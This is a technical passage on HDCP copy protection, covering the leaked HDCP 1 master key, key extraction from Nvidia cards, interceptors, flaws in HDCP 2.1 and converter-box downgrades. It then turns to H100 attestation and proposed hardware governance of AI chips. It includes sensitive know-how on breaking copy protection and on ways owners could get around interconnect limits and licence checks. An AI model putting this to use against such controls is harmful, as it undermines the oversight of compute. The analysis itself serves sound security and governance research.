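Nvidia could have limited the damage by making the encryption of each HDCP key depend on the individual GPU. Each GPU had its own 40-bit key, set in tiny fuses on the chip. But the speakers found that the key protecting the HDCP key was not tied to a particular device, so once they had worked out how to decrypt the HDCP key on one card, they could decrypt the keys on the other 44 with little extra effort. Using the 40-bit key would probably only have slowed them down, because a computer can try all of the roughly one trillion possible values.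 A longer device-specific key would have been a serious obstacle.

The speakers could exploit these choices only because the processor also had bugs. Gaps in its rules about what unsigned code could do with the secrets let the group recover values that no outsider was meant to read. An undocumented instruction delayed them for a while, but they concluded that it added only obscurity. Bugs of this kind are hard to rule out in any chip. The shared secrets, however, were a design decision, and because of them a bug that might have exposed Nvidia's device keys one at a time exposed the keys of a whole product line.

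Nvidia had already fixed the bugs in the next generation of the processor, which came out before the speakers had looked at any version, so they had to buy specific cards. The vulnerable version was in only three products, one low-end GPU and two motherboard chipsets.

The fix did not protect HDCP, because shops were still selling the old cards and the group needed only a few dozen. Several hundred companies had licences, and the master key was only as safe as the worst-protected product that any of them had sold in sufficient numbers. The group had been unable to get keys from Macs, at least for a while. Apple's protection may have been better, but it didn't help anyone else, because the group moved on to an easier product.

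Revocation would not have helped either. The licensor could not easily tell which cards the group had used, because of the random numbers in the published table. Even if it had identified and revoked them, this would mostly have affected people outside the group, since Newegg presumably resold at least some of the returned cards.

After hackers defeated the start-up protections of Nintendo's Switch console, which contains an Nvidia chip, Nintendo later tried to restore them with a newer version of the same security processor. Hackers broke that version too, through a different flaw. Nvidia's current AI accelerators use different, much newer identification mechanisms, which a later section describes.

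### Using the key without making a chip

Intel first argued that the key would be hard to use. Waldrop told Prince that a pirate would have to "build a box, make a chip that implements it", and that "those things aren't trivial". Waldrop also told Dark Reading, in *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, that Intel did not believe the key could be used in software, though another reporter got the more cautious answer "never say never".

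Software that could decrypt HDCP appeared within two weeks. Rob Johnson and Mikhail Rubnich of Stony Brook University in New York published a free implementation of HDCP's cipher and handshake for other researchers and developers, as reported in *Software HDCP workaround released* (Mason, 2010). Intel had designed the cipher for small circuits that manipulate individual bits, a task ordinary processors do slowly. Johnson and Rubnich made it faster by rearranging the data so that one processor instruction did the same operation on many bits at once.

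The researchers' program could encrypt about 180 frames of 640 by 480 pixels per second on one core of a 2.33 GHz Intel server processor, or about 55 million pixels per second. High-definition video of 1920 by 1080 pixels (1080p) at 30 frames per second needs about 62 million, so the program was slightly too slow on one core, as rtj acknowledged in *HDCP Encryption/Decryption Code Released*. The researchers expected two cores of a high-end processor to be enough.

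Intel was therefore wrong that decryption required a chip, but it was right that software alone could not capture a film from the cable. Most televisions and players connect through HDMI, and an ordinary computer has no HDMI input, so someone would still need hardware to receive the video and pass it to the program.

### The Bochum interceptor

Intel's claim about the cost of such hardware interested Tim Güneysu, who led a research group on secure hardware at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. He and Benno Lomb, a final-year student, set out to measure what a complete break of HDCP would cost. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011), they never intended to find a way to make illegal copies.

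They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after buying it, so they didn't have to make their own chip. The FPGA came on an ordinary development board with HDMI connectors. The university put the material cost at about 200 euros. Other figures circulated because the board cost $349, or $199 at the academic price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit*.

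The board sat between a Blu-ray player and a television and intercepted the traffic without either device detecting it. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) reports that the board could connect any monitor without HDCP to a protected source, extract the secret session keys the two devices had agreed on, and decrypt the video in real time.

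The last of these worked at 720p and 1080i. Both have about half as many pixels per second as 1080p at 60 frames per second, so the cheap board could not handle everything a player might send. The limit came from the hardware's speed, not HDCP's security, so a faster FPGA should overcome it. The researchers sent the decrypted picture to an unprotected screen, which is easier than recording it.

HDCP's designers had designed the system to use few logic gates, which made it cheap to build into a television and, unintentionally, into an interceptor.

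The university thought its device would interest few pirates, because simpler methods existed, but saw "a real threat" to security-critical systems, such as those of public authorities or the military. It did not name any system that relied on HDCP for confidentiality. HDCP was designed to prevent copying, but if an organisation did use it to keep the contents of its screens confidential, a spy with access to the cable could read the picture after September 2010.

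### NeTV

One month later, on 29 December 2011, the hardware designer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, presented a device that used the master key without decrypting any video. NeTV was a small box that sat on the cable between a player and a television and drew web content over the picture, such as a strip of Twitter messages during a political debate. Such a product was very hard to make under an HDCP licence, as bunnie (2011) explained in *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. A licensed overlay box would normally have to decrypt the video, add the new image and encrypt the result, and the licensor feared that people would turn such boxes into copiers.

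NeTV only monitored the handshake, recording both KSVs as the player authenticated the television as usual. It computed the secret shared by the player and television from the KSVs and the master key. It could then run the HDCP cipher in step with the player and generate the same cipher bits for each pixel. Where the overlay belonged, NeTV replaced each of the player's encrypted pixels with one of its own, encrypted with the same bits. It passed on all the other pixels unchanged, and the television decrypted the whole picture as if it had come from the player.

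The television could not detect the substitution because HDCP 1 encrypts the video without checking that it arrives unaltered. bunnie argues that Intel left out this check deliberately. Video cables introduce many errors, and viewers hardly notice even one wrong bit in 10,000, but a strict check would reject every frame that contained one. Passing it would have required better cables and error correction, which cost money. Authentication at the start of a session therefore proved little about the pixels that came later, even though both the player and the television were genuine.

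Some of NeTV's limits followed from bunnie's decision not to decrypt video. It could replace a pixel but could not make an overlay translucent, because blending two images requires knowing the colours of both. It also could not start an HDCP connection by itself, so it worked only for people who already owned a licensed player and a licensed display. Other limits came from the hardware. For example, NeTV could not process 3D video, so it removed 3D from the television's list of supported formats before the player received the list, and the player never offered 3D.

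bunnie wanted the device to show that the master key had a legitimate commercial use, an argument about US copyright law that a later section takes up. It was a real product, and the electronics shop Adafruit sold it. But its restraint was a matter of programming. A box that has the right cipher bits for every pixel can decrypt the picture as easily as it can overwrite it, and Lomb and Güneysu had just done so with the same family of FPGA. Since bunnie published the complete design, a buyer with the right skills could have removed the restriction.

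Revocation was also ineffective against NeTV, but for a different reason than with forged displays. NeTV had no KSV of its own and used only those of its customers' equipment, so the licensor could have blocked it only by revoking the customers' licensed players and televisions.

### Why the key mattered little to copying

The HDCP master key cannot decrypt a disc, because HDCP protects only the video sent over the cable. A Blu-ray disc has its own encryption, called AACS, which some discs supplement with a second system, BD+. The player removes this encryption, decompresses the film, and encrypts it again with HDCP to send it to the television. The loss of the master key in 2010 therefore differed from the breaking of DVD encryption in 1999, when hackers wrote a small program that saved films from the discs to a hard disk.

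Pirates did not need the master key, because they could already copy the discs. Tools for doing so were freely available, the Washington Post noted that week, and an unnamed lawyer told the paper that the HDCP break had "no commercial meaning", according to M+E Daily's *Implications of Reported HDCP Encryption Crack*. People could also buy receivers that recorded high-definition television broadcasts directly, as LBeee pointed out in *$350 Hardware Cracks HDMI Copy Protection*.

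A copy from the disc is also better and much smaller than one from the cable. The cable carries uncompressed video, so a two-hour 1080p film at 24 frames per second and three bytes per pixel comes to about 1.1 terabytes, while a standard two-layer Blu-ray disc holds 50 gigabytes. A pirate recording from the cable would have to compress the film again as it arrived, losing some quality. This was difficult in 2010, when Paul Kocher, chief scientist at the security firm Cryptography Research, told Cablefax that good real-time video encoders were "still fairly hard to make". He still expected someone to build a capture device within a few years, but did not expect it to affect piracy much in the immediate future.

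HDCP's authentication had still failed completely. Anyone could now make a device that every HDCP 1 source would accept, and Irwin told a reporter that there was "no information barrier" left to building a recorder that posed as a repeater. The damage was small because pirates could already get films by an easier route, and a single good copy is enough to supply the whole internet. If HDCP had been the only thing stopping them, the same failure would have done far more damage.

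Some in the industry expected such a case. Studios were reportedly planning to offer new films on demand before they came out on disc, and HDCP was one of the "digitally secure interfaces" that were supposed to make this safe. The technology site Engadget raised this point immediately, according to M+E Daily. A film released only on demand has no disc to copy, so recording it from the cable becomes more attractive.

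Very little changed for ordinary buyers. Intel said HDCP had a large installed base and several hundred licensees that would go on using it. Edward Felten, who wrote Princeton CITP's post on the master key, also expected mainstream manufacturers to keep taking licences, because he thought HDCP had always been less a security system than "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

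## HDCP 2: certificates, a distance check and coexistence with the old version

The licensor published HDCP 2.0 on 23 October 2008, almost two years before the HDCP 1 master key appeared on Pastebin. The new version was apparently meant to extend HDCP to new kinds of connection. According to Digital Content Protection LLC's *How is HDCP implemented?*, HDCP 1 protects uncompressed video on common cables such as DVI and HDMI. Version 2.0 added stronger encryption and a distance check so that devices could also send compressed video over wireless links.

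The designers started again instead of repairing the old system. They used RSA in place of the secret table and AES in place of Intel's own cipher. Both are standard algorithms that cryptographers had studied for years. As a result, an HDCP 2 device can connect to an HDCP 1 device only if it also contains the old circuits or the owner puts a converter between them.

### The new handshake

Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012), a draft of version 2.2, sets out this exchange:

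1. The source sends a 64-bit random number. The sink returns its certificate, which contains a 40-bit identifier, the sink's public key and the licensor's signature on both. The sink also sends a bit that marks whether it is a repeater.
2. The source checks the signature with the licensor's public key, which every source contains. It also looks for the sink's identifier on the revocation list.
3. The source picks a random 128-bit session secret, encrypts it with the sink's public key and sends it.
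4. The sink decrypts the session secret with its private key and uses it to compute a 256-bit response to the source's random number. The source does the same calculation, and stops unless a matching response arrives within one second.
5. The sink encrypts the session secret with a key of its own and gives the result to the source to store.
6. The source sends another random number and times the sink's answer, which must arrive within 7 milliseconds.
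7. The source picks a 128-bit key for the video, encrypts it with a value derived from the session secret, and sends it. Both devices then run AES with this key and a secret constant that is the same in every licensed device.

The specification calls the session secret a "Master Key", but it is unrelated to HDCP 1's master key. Each source creates a new session secret for each sink.

A sink sends its certificate to any source that requests it, so anyone can obtain a copy. A copied certificate is useless by itself, since only the matching private key can decrypt the session secret in step 4. Guessing the response doesn't work either, because it is 256 bits long, compared with 16 in HDCP 1.

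Step 5, named "pairing" in the specification, only saves time when the same two devices connect again. It doesn't restrict a source to one sink, as pairing did in the printer example. RSA decryption is slow on a cheap chip, so when the devices reconnect, the source sends back the encrypted session secret and the sink recovers it with AES. This is much faster, and the time limit falls from one second to 200 milliseconds. The sink computes the AES key from its RSA private key, so it doesn't need secure memory for a separate secret from every source.

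Repeaters work much as before, although HDCP 2 allows only four levels of them and 32 devices, down from seven levels and 128 devices.

### How near is near enough

An HDMI cable usually connects devices in the same room, but a network can connect devices that are far apart. Without step 6, someone could send a film from a licensed player to a licensed television in another country.

The time limit is loose. Light travels about 2,100 kilometres in 7 milliseconds, so a signal can make the round trip to a sink up to about 1,050 kilometres away, or about 700 kilometres in optical fibre, where light is slower. The real range is shorter because the sink needs time to calculate its answer and network equipment adds delays. *Enabling Faster, More Secure Content with HDCP 2.x* (Lee, 2021) gives a limit of 20 milliseconds for HDMI in version 2.3. This longer limit is probably there because the cable's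 control channel is slow, and it would allow up to 2,000 kilometres of fibre.

If the sink fails, the source can try again up to 1,023 times, and the sink needs to pass only once. This helps on a busy wireless network, where some messages arrive late, but it also means that the result depends on the fastest of up to 1,024 attempts. The check can exclude a sink on another continent, but not one in a neighbouring home.

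### What one stolen device key is worth

Anyone with forty suitable device keys could work out the HDCP 1 master key, because each device key was a sum of numbers from the same table. The RSA keys in HDCP 2 are not derived from a shared table, so they cannot be combined in this way to recover a master key.

An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers. Suppose a sink's primes are 5 and 11. Its public key consists of their product, 55, and an exponent, 3. To send the secret 8, the source computes 8³ = 512, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 17. The sink raises 17 to the power of its private exponent, 7, divides by 55 and recovers the secret as the remainder, 8.

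The private exponent is calculated from the primes, 5 and 11. Multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, must give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and by 10, which are one less than each prime. The number 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone who can factor 55 can therefore find the private exponent. Factoring a product of about 300 digits is very hard, and nobody knows a practical way to find the private exponent without doing so.

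Each sink has its own two primes, chosen at random. As long as the random numbers are good, extracting keys from any number of sinks reveals nothing about another sink's key. It doesn't reveal the licensor's private key either, because the licensor uses that key only to sign certificates, and the key can't be recovered from the signatures. If the hackers who bought 45 graphics cards had extracted 45 HDCP 2 keys instead, they could have copied those 45 sinks but not created a new one.

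| Secret | Who holds it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Session secret | One source and one sink | Pose as that sink to that source |
| Sink's private key | One sink | Pose as that sink to any source |
| Shared constant | Every licensed device | Build an unlicensed source whose picture licensed sinks can show |
| Licensor's private key | The licensor | Create new sinks that every source accepts |

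The licensor generates the sinks' private keys and issues them to manufacturers, so a careless manufacturer can still leak them, as some did with HDCP 1. Version 2.3 has stricter requirements meant to make the keys harder to extract, including a hardware root of trust (a protected circuit that the rest of the security depends on) and checks for tampering while the device runs (Neustadter, 2022, *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3*).

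If a key leaks anyway, revocation works as intended, because the thief can't replace the revoked identifier with a new one without the licensor's signature. But Digital Content Protection LLC only requires HDCP 2 devices to be able to store a revocation list of 5,116 bytes, which has room for 944 identifiers. Extensions can make the list longer, but a device that supports only the basic format doesn't have to store the extensions.

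Stephen Balogh, the licensor's president, says it has issued more than 11 billion keys. The list's 944 places also have to hold revoked HDCP 1 devices, since each version's list includes the other's. That is enough room to block a few stolen keys that someone has copied into thousands of devices, but not enough if a flaw like the one in Nvidia's old security processor exposed a different key in every unit of a popular product.

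### The source has no identity

Unlike an HDCP 1 source, which has a KSV and a device key, an HDCP 2 source has no certificate, private key or identifier. Intel's guide for chip designers shows that the key memory of a version 2.3 source contains only the 128-bit shared constant.

A sink will therefore complete the handshake with any source. The handshake doesn't use the shared constant, but encrypting and decrypting video does, so an unlicensed source still can't show a picture on the sink. The licensor also can't revoke a source, because sources have no identifier to put on the revocation list.

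This is as reasonable for protecting films as it was in HDCP 1, but it lets an attacker make a sink perform calculations with its private key as often as the attacker likes. That made a small mistake in version 2.1 serious.

### Two mistakes in version 2.1

In August 2012, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, analysed HDCP 2.1 on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, to show readers how to look for flaws in a protocol. He believed that no product used version 2.1 yet, but several did, so he took the post down to give manufacturers time to respond. He republished it three weeks later as *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1*. By then the licensor had drafted version 2.2.

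The more serious flaw was in step 5, where the sink encrypts the session secret and sends it to the source. The sink generated a mask of pseudo-random bits and flipped each bit of the secret where the mask had a one. Applying the same mask again flips the bits back, so the sink must never use a mask twice. But in version 2.1, the mask depended only on a fixed key inside the sink and the random number the source had sent in step 1. An impostor source could send a number that a genuine source had used before, make the sink repeat the old mask, and uncover the genuine source's session secret.

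With this secret, the impostor could pose as the sink whenever the genuine source reconnected, without having opened either device. Green added that the impostor might also decrypt recordings of earlier sessions if it had the shared constant too. Martin Kaiser, another researcher, confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

The damage was limited to one source and one sink at a time, and the sink's private key remained secret. Still, Irwin had warned in 2001 about similar mistakes with HDCP 1's random numbers. HDCP 2.1 sinks generated their own random number, but the designers left it out of the mask. Version 2.2 added it to the mask, so a source can no longer force the sink to repeat one. Under the draft, sources were also not to store session secrets if either device used an older version.

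Alon Ziv of Discretix, a security company, had already found the other flaw, in the distance check. Some chips were too slow to calculate an answer within 7 milliseconds, so the designers had added a second form of the check. In the ordinary form, the source starts its timer when it sends the random number, and the sink answers as soon as it can. In the form for slow chips, the sink calculates the answer first and reports that it is ready. The source then starts the timer and sends half of the expected answer, and the sink replies with the other half.

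Each form worked by itself, but both used the same calculation, and the devices chose between them by exchanging settings that an attacker on the connection could change. The attacker could make the source use the form for slow chips while the sink used the ordinary one. The sink would then send its full answer immediately, and the attacker, waiting near the source, could deliver the correct half once the timer started. In Green's example, the source was in New York and the sink was in China. The attack would not work with a sink that supported only the form for slow chips.

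Version 2.2 changed the calculation in one of the forms, so a response calculated for one is no longer valid for the other. According to Lee, version 2.3 on HDMI also includes both devices' settings in the calculation of the response in step 4, so authentication fails if anyone changes them in transit. Video Services Forum's *Internet Protocol Media Experience (IPMX)* (2024), a recommendation for sending HDCP video over professional networks, requires every device to support the form for slow chips, which removes the choice between forms.

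The first HDCP 2 specification for HDMI, from February 2013, was already version 2.2. The flaws therefore mainly affected wireless products, such as phones and televisions that used Miracast.

Both flaws came from the way the designers had combined sound algorithms. Green thought the handshake was so similar to TLS, the protocol that secures websites, that the designers could have just used TLS. The distance check was especially hard to get right. According to Neustadter, the licensor changed it again for sources in July 2021, almost thirteen years after it first appeared, and gave manufacturers up to 18 months to comply.

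### A shared constant and ageing keys

Version 2.3, which W3C dates to February 2018 for HDMI and January 2019 for DisplayPort, kept the shared constant. Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture* states that chip designers must load the constant into every sink, along with the sink's own private key and certificate.

The licensor gives the constant, which is the same in every device, only to companies that have signed its licence. Its main purpose may be to stop others from building compatible products, since it adds little to the encryption once thousands of engineers and billions of devices have it. If someone published it, the licensor could not replace it without making existing devices incompatible with new ones. But because HDCP 2 does not use the constant for authentication, publishing it would not let anyone forge a sink.

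The sinks' RSA keys were 1024 bits long in the 2012 draft and almost certainly still are. Neustadter gives 2048 bits for version 2.3, but Intel's memory layout has room for two 512-bit primes, whose product has 1024 bits. The certificate is also the same length as in 2012, so a longer public key would not fit.

1024-bit keys are becoming feasible to break. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September 2026 with help from the company's AI model, Claude. The public record had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computation as factoring an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs.

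An attacker who can factor such numbers doesn't need to take a television apart, because the television sends its certificate on request and the certificate contains the number to factor. But all that computation yields only one television's private key, which the licensor can then revoke. A film pirate would probably find it cheaper to extract a key from a badly protected chip. A spy who had recorded the traffic to one screen might find the computation worthwhile, because the screen's private key, together with the shared constant, would decrypt the recordings.

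The licensor's 3072-bit root key is still far too long to break, so the weakening of the device keys does not threaten it. But the device keys will be hard to replace, because HDCP 2 certificates have no expiry date and existing sources can read only the present format. A longer device key would require a new kind of certificate, and existing sources would reject televisions that had only that kind.

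### The way back to HDCP 1

When HDCP 2 arrived, people already owned many HDCP 1 displays, and the licensor did not want to make them useless. It therefore allowed converters, which are repeaters with HDCP 2 on the input and HDCP 1 on the output. A converter authenticates each display with the HDCP 1 handshake and reports the displays' KSVs to the source.

After September 2010, anyone could forge an HDCP 1 display and connect it to a converter's output. Version 2.1, published ten months later, let film companies keep selected video away from HDCP 1 devices. The source labels each video stream as Type 0 or Type 1. Repeaters may send Type 0 streams to any HDCP device, but must not send Type 1 streams to HDCP 1 devices. They also report whether any HDCP 1 devices are connected, so that the source can stop sending. Ultra-high-definition video was the obvious choice for Type 1. AMD's *HDCP 2.2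 v1.0 Product Guide* (2019) describes the usual practice of using HDCP 2.2 for ultra-high definition and HDCP 1.4 for lower resolutions.

These rules work only if a repeater identifies itself as one. The rules required any box between a source and a display to present itself as a "Repeater". According to *From the most persecuted to the first ever fully compliant device*, a statement by the converter-box maker HDfury, other manufacturers' boxes all presented themselves as a "Receiver", the term for a device at the end of the chain. HDfury was advertising its own box as the first exception and selling advice on compliance, so "all" may be an exaggeration, but its explanation of the method fits the specification.

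When a sink reports that it is not a repeater, the source skips the repeater stage and receives no list of the devices connected further along. It therefore can't detect an HDCP 1 display, and it sends Type 1 video as it would to a new television. The box decrypts the video, encrypts it again with HDCP 1.4 and passes it on. Anyone with the published master key can then decrypt the film, even though it left the player under a certificate system with a 3072-bit root.

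The box needed only a genuine certificate, presumably from a licensed chip, and one false bit. It did not have to break any of HDCP 2's cryptography. The bit is not part of the certificate, so the licensor's signature doesn't cover it. The response in step 4 depends on the bit, which prevents someone on the cable from changing it, but the box's maker can set it either way.

Adding the type of device to the certificate would not have been a simple fix, because a repeater may change roles. Video Services Forum quotes a rule that a repeater with no active devices connected to its output must identify itself as an ordinary receiver to receive video, and must then not pass the video on. A home-cinema amplifier with no television attached therefore sends the same bit as a converter box that is secretly feeding an HDCP 1 display, so the source can't distinguish between them.

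Converter boxes can be revoked because a box can't invent a new identifier for itself. But each unit is supposed to have its own identifier, so revoking even a thousand boxes would take more entries than the basic list can hold. This may help explain why the licensor and a film studio went to court over the boxes, as a later section describes.

The licensor could close this route by ending support for HDCP 1, but that would cut off all the older displays. It still licenses HDCP 1, and in March 2024 it raised its fees for both HDCP 1 and HDCP 2 device keys. HDCP 2.2 Pro, its professional version for places such as stadiums and airports, distributes video to thousands of displays that, according to Balogh, may use any version of HDCP. Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide* (2025), published fifteen years after the master key became public, still gives chip designers both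 HDCP 1.3 and HDCP 2.3.

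## How AI accelerators prove identity today and what governance proposals would add

An HDCP 2 television proves its identity with its own private key and a certificate that traces back to the licensor. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator for data centres, does much the same, with Nvidia in the licensor's place. The H100 proves its identity to the computer that sends it work, but a governed accelerator would have to check a controller's identity before starting work.

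### How an H100 proves that it is genuine

Nvidia designed this identity check for cloud customers. A company that rents a GPU may not want the cloud provider's staff to see its model or data, so it runs its software in a virtual machine whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. Before the software sends anything to the GPU, the company needs evidence that the GPU is a real H100 with approved firmware.

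Nvidia has published only an outline of the scheme. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from Nvidia's patents, its open-source drivers and experiments on a server with eight H100s:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to make a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with the identity key.
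3. The driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authentication between devices. The two sides agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
4. The customer's verification software collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead through two intermediate keys to Nvidia's root key.
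5. The software checks the signatures and asks an online Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
6. The GPU sends a report with 64 fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key. The software compares them with a signed list of approved values from Nvidia.
7. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

In step 4, the software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. Step 2 ties the attestation key to the firmware, so a chip that starts with different firmware gets a different key. Each H100 also has its own identity key, whereas Nvidia's 2010 cards all had the same built-in secrets.

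### The host checks the GPU

In this scheme, the H100 acts as the HDCP sink and the customer's software as the source, which withholds the data until the GPU has authenticated itself. Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU requests a certificate from the host. SPDM would allow such a step, since versions 1.2 and later support mutual authentication.

At start-up, the driver delivers firmware files to the H100 GPU, which runs them only if they carry a valid Nvidia signature. This check shows that the code came from Nvidia, but not which other devices are in the server.

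Some H100 systems also have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that takes part in starting the GPU. This chip checks the GPU's firmware, but the GPU doesn't check the chip, so it isn't the kind of controller that governance proposals need. An Nvidia engineer's description of the start-up sequence, which Gu and colleagues cite, includes the chip only "if present", so the GPU can apparently start without it.

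Neither Gu and colleagues nor the governance proposals discussed below describe a commercially available accelerator that authenticates a separate controller and will not run without it.

The H100 also works without its identity check, which is part of a confidential mode that the operator can leave off. Nvidia doesn't try to stop a cloud provider from shutting down a customer's work, because the customer's main worry is theft. A regulator would instead worry that the owner keeps the accelerator running after removing whatever was supposed to limit it.

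Some governance measures need only the existing kind of check, in which the accelerator proves its identity to someone else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could report their location, so that owners could show they had not passed the chips on to a banned buyer. In a method Ansari describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. As in HDCP 2's distance check, the signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

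### Links between GPUs

Large AI models need many GPUs, and checking each GPU doesn't protect the connections between them. In the H100 servers that Gu and colleagues tested, GPUs exchange data through four switches over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Someone with access to the switches or links could read or change the data.

Nvidia's first software for confidential mode avoided this problem by allowing each virtual machine only one GPU. A later version allows several but encrypts only the traffic between the GPUs and the main processor, leaving NVLink unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia had suggested as much by early 2025 but had given no public details.

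Gu and colleagues explain that encrypted links would require a key for each pair of GPUs, which means 28 keys for an eight-GPU server and 2,556 for a rack of 72 GPUs. Encryption alone would not verify that the device at the other end of a link was genuine. The GPUs would also have to check each other's certificates or get their keys from a trusted program that had already verified the GPUs.

### A processor and its security chip

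Many servers already have a similar problem between two of their chips, the processor and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a security chip that stores fingerprints of the software the processor started with. It can sign these fingerprints for an outside checker, and it can withhold secrets unless the fingerprints are correct. In many servers the TPM is a separate chip, connected to the processor by wires on the circuit board. Someone who inserts a small device into this connection can discard the fingerprint of a tampered operating system and send the TPM the fingerprint of a genuine one.

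The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, describes a defence in its *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, released as a draft for comment in May 2026. The processor derives its own identity key from a built-in secret and fingerprints of its firmware, and a certificate chain connects this key to the processor's manufacturer. Before opening a session with the TPM, the firmware records the TPM's public key in a protected part of the processor. This changes the processor's identity key and adds the TPM's public key to its certificate. The two chips then communicate through an encrypted SPDM session, so the firmware detects dropped or altered commands.

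An attacker might respond by temporarily swapping the TPM for an imitation. During start-up, the imitation would receive the true fingerprints while the attacker fed false ones to the real TPM. The attacker would then reconnect the real TPM, which would sign the false fingerprints. But the processor's certificate would show that the true fingerprints had gone to a different TPM. Each later stage of start-up also checks that the TPM's key matches the one the previous stage used.

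If the firmware detects interference, it closes the session and disables the processor's identity key until the next restart. The computer can keep running, but it can't prove which software it runs or use the secrets that the TPM has locked to that key.

The Trusted Computing Group makes it optional for the processor to check that the TPM is genuine. It leaves that to a remote verifier, a separate computer that examines both chips' certificates and checks whether the two belong together. This makes repairs easier, because nobody has to pair the chips in advance. But an imitation TPM with newly made keys could complete the session, and only the remote verifier would reject it. A cloud company can have its verifier keep customers' data away from a suspicious server. A governed accelerator in a hostile owner's building would have to either check the controller on its own or depend on an outside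 verifier for something it needs.

The TPM can also lock a secret to one processor's identity key, so that no other processor can use it. This has a similar effect to pairing but makes updates harder, because new firmware changes the processor's key and the processor can then no longer use the secret. The draft does not cover how to transfer secrets to the new key.

### Limiting which accelerators work together

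RAND, a US research organisation, proposed two mechanisms for AI chips in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" from US export controls. Under such an exemption, companies might be free to sell a powerful chip abroad if it had a built-in limit.

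One of the mechanisms, the **fixed set**, limits how many chips can work together. As Ansari describes it, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with other members of an authorised group. A similar proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100's NVLink can carry.

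In a fixed set, accelerators have to authenticate each other, which they can do without a separate controller. Ansari's summary doesn't specify a root key, but the chipmaker's would be the obvious choice because the chipmaker already certifies every chip. An accelerator that failed the check would still run, but its connection to the others would be slow. Petrie and Aarne suggest enforcing a similar limit with encryption, by giving the key only to the chosen GPUs.

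The fixed set relies on the fact that groups of GPUs training a model together must constantly combine their results, while groups answering users' questions can work separately. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, which is still under their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

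They also tried to get round the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone and shares its results only occasionally. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which were easy to detect. If the limit were enforced, those 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send, whereas the 10 terabytes from ordinary training would take about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second. Sharing results less often would narrow the gap. Ansari notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

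Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic with software on the servers themselves, and they acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify these measurements. They mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of each tray of GPUs. Such a card is a separate controller and can limit traffic without the accelerator authenticating it. But this works only if the owner can't replace the card or connect the GPUs by another route.

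### Licences that expire

RAND's other mechanism, **offline licensing**, makes a chip depend on regular permission from a regulator or another authority. According to Ansari, a GPU with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells access to features already built into its processors.

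In this scheme, the accelerator authenticates a message rather than a device. It contains the authority's public key and uses it to check the signature on each licence. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence to it.

Petrie and Aarne think a chipmaker may be able to add such a check to existing accelerators with new firmware. Chips that accept only signed firmware would prevent the owner from removing the check, and many can also block the owner from reinstalling an earlier version. But the owner would first have to install the new firmware.

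The regulator could also issue the next licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the accelerators had followed the rules, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. If that evidence came from a controller, the accelerator would depend on the controller without having to authenticate it, because the controller would prove its identity to the regulator and the accelerator would check only the regulator's signature. An owner with a forged controller would therefore have to deceive the regulator, who can keep its revocation list up to date and investigate anything suspicious.

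A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie proposes **embedded off-switches**, which put thousands of separate checks in the accelerator's circuits. Each one is in a small "security block" that also does a job the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data. The block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce. The owner sends it to the authority, which signs a licence for that nonce.
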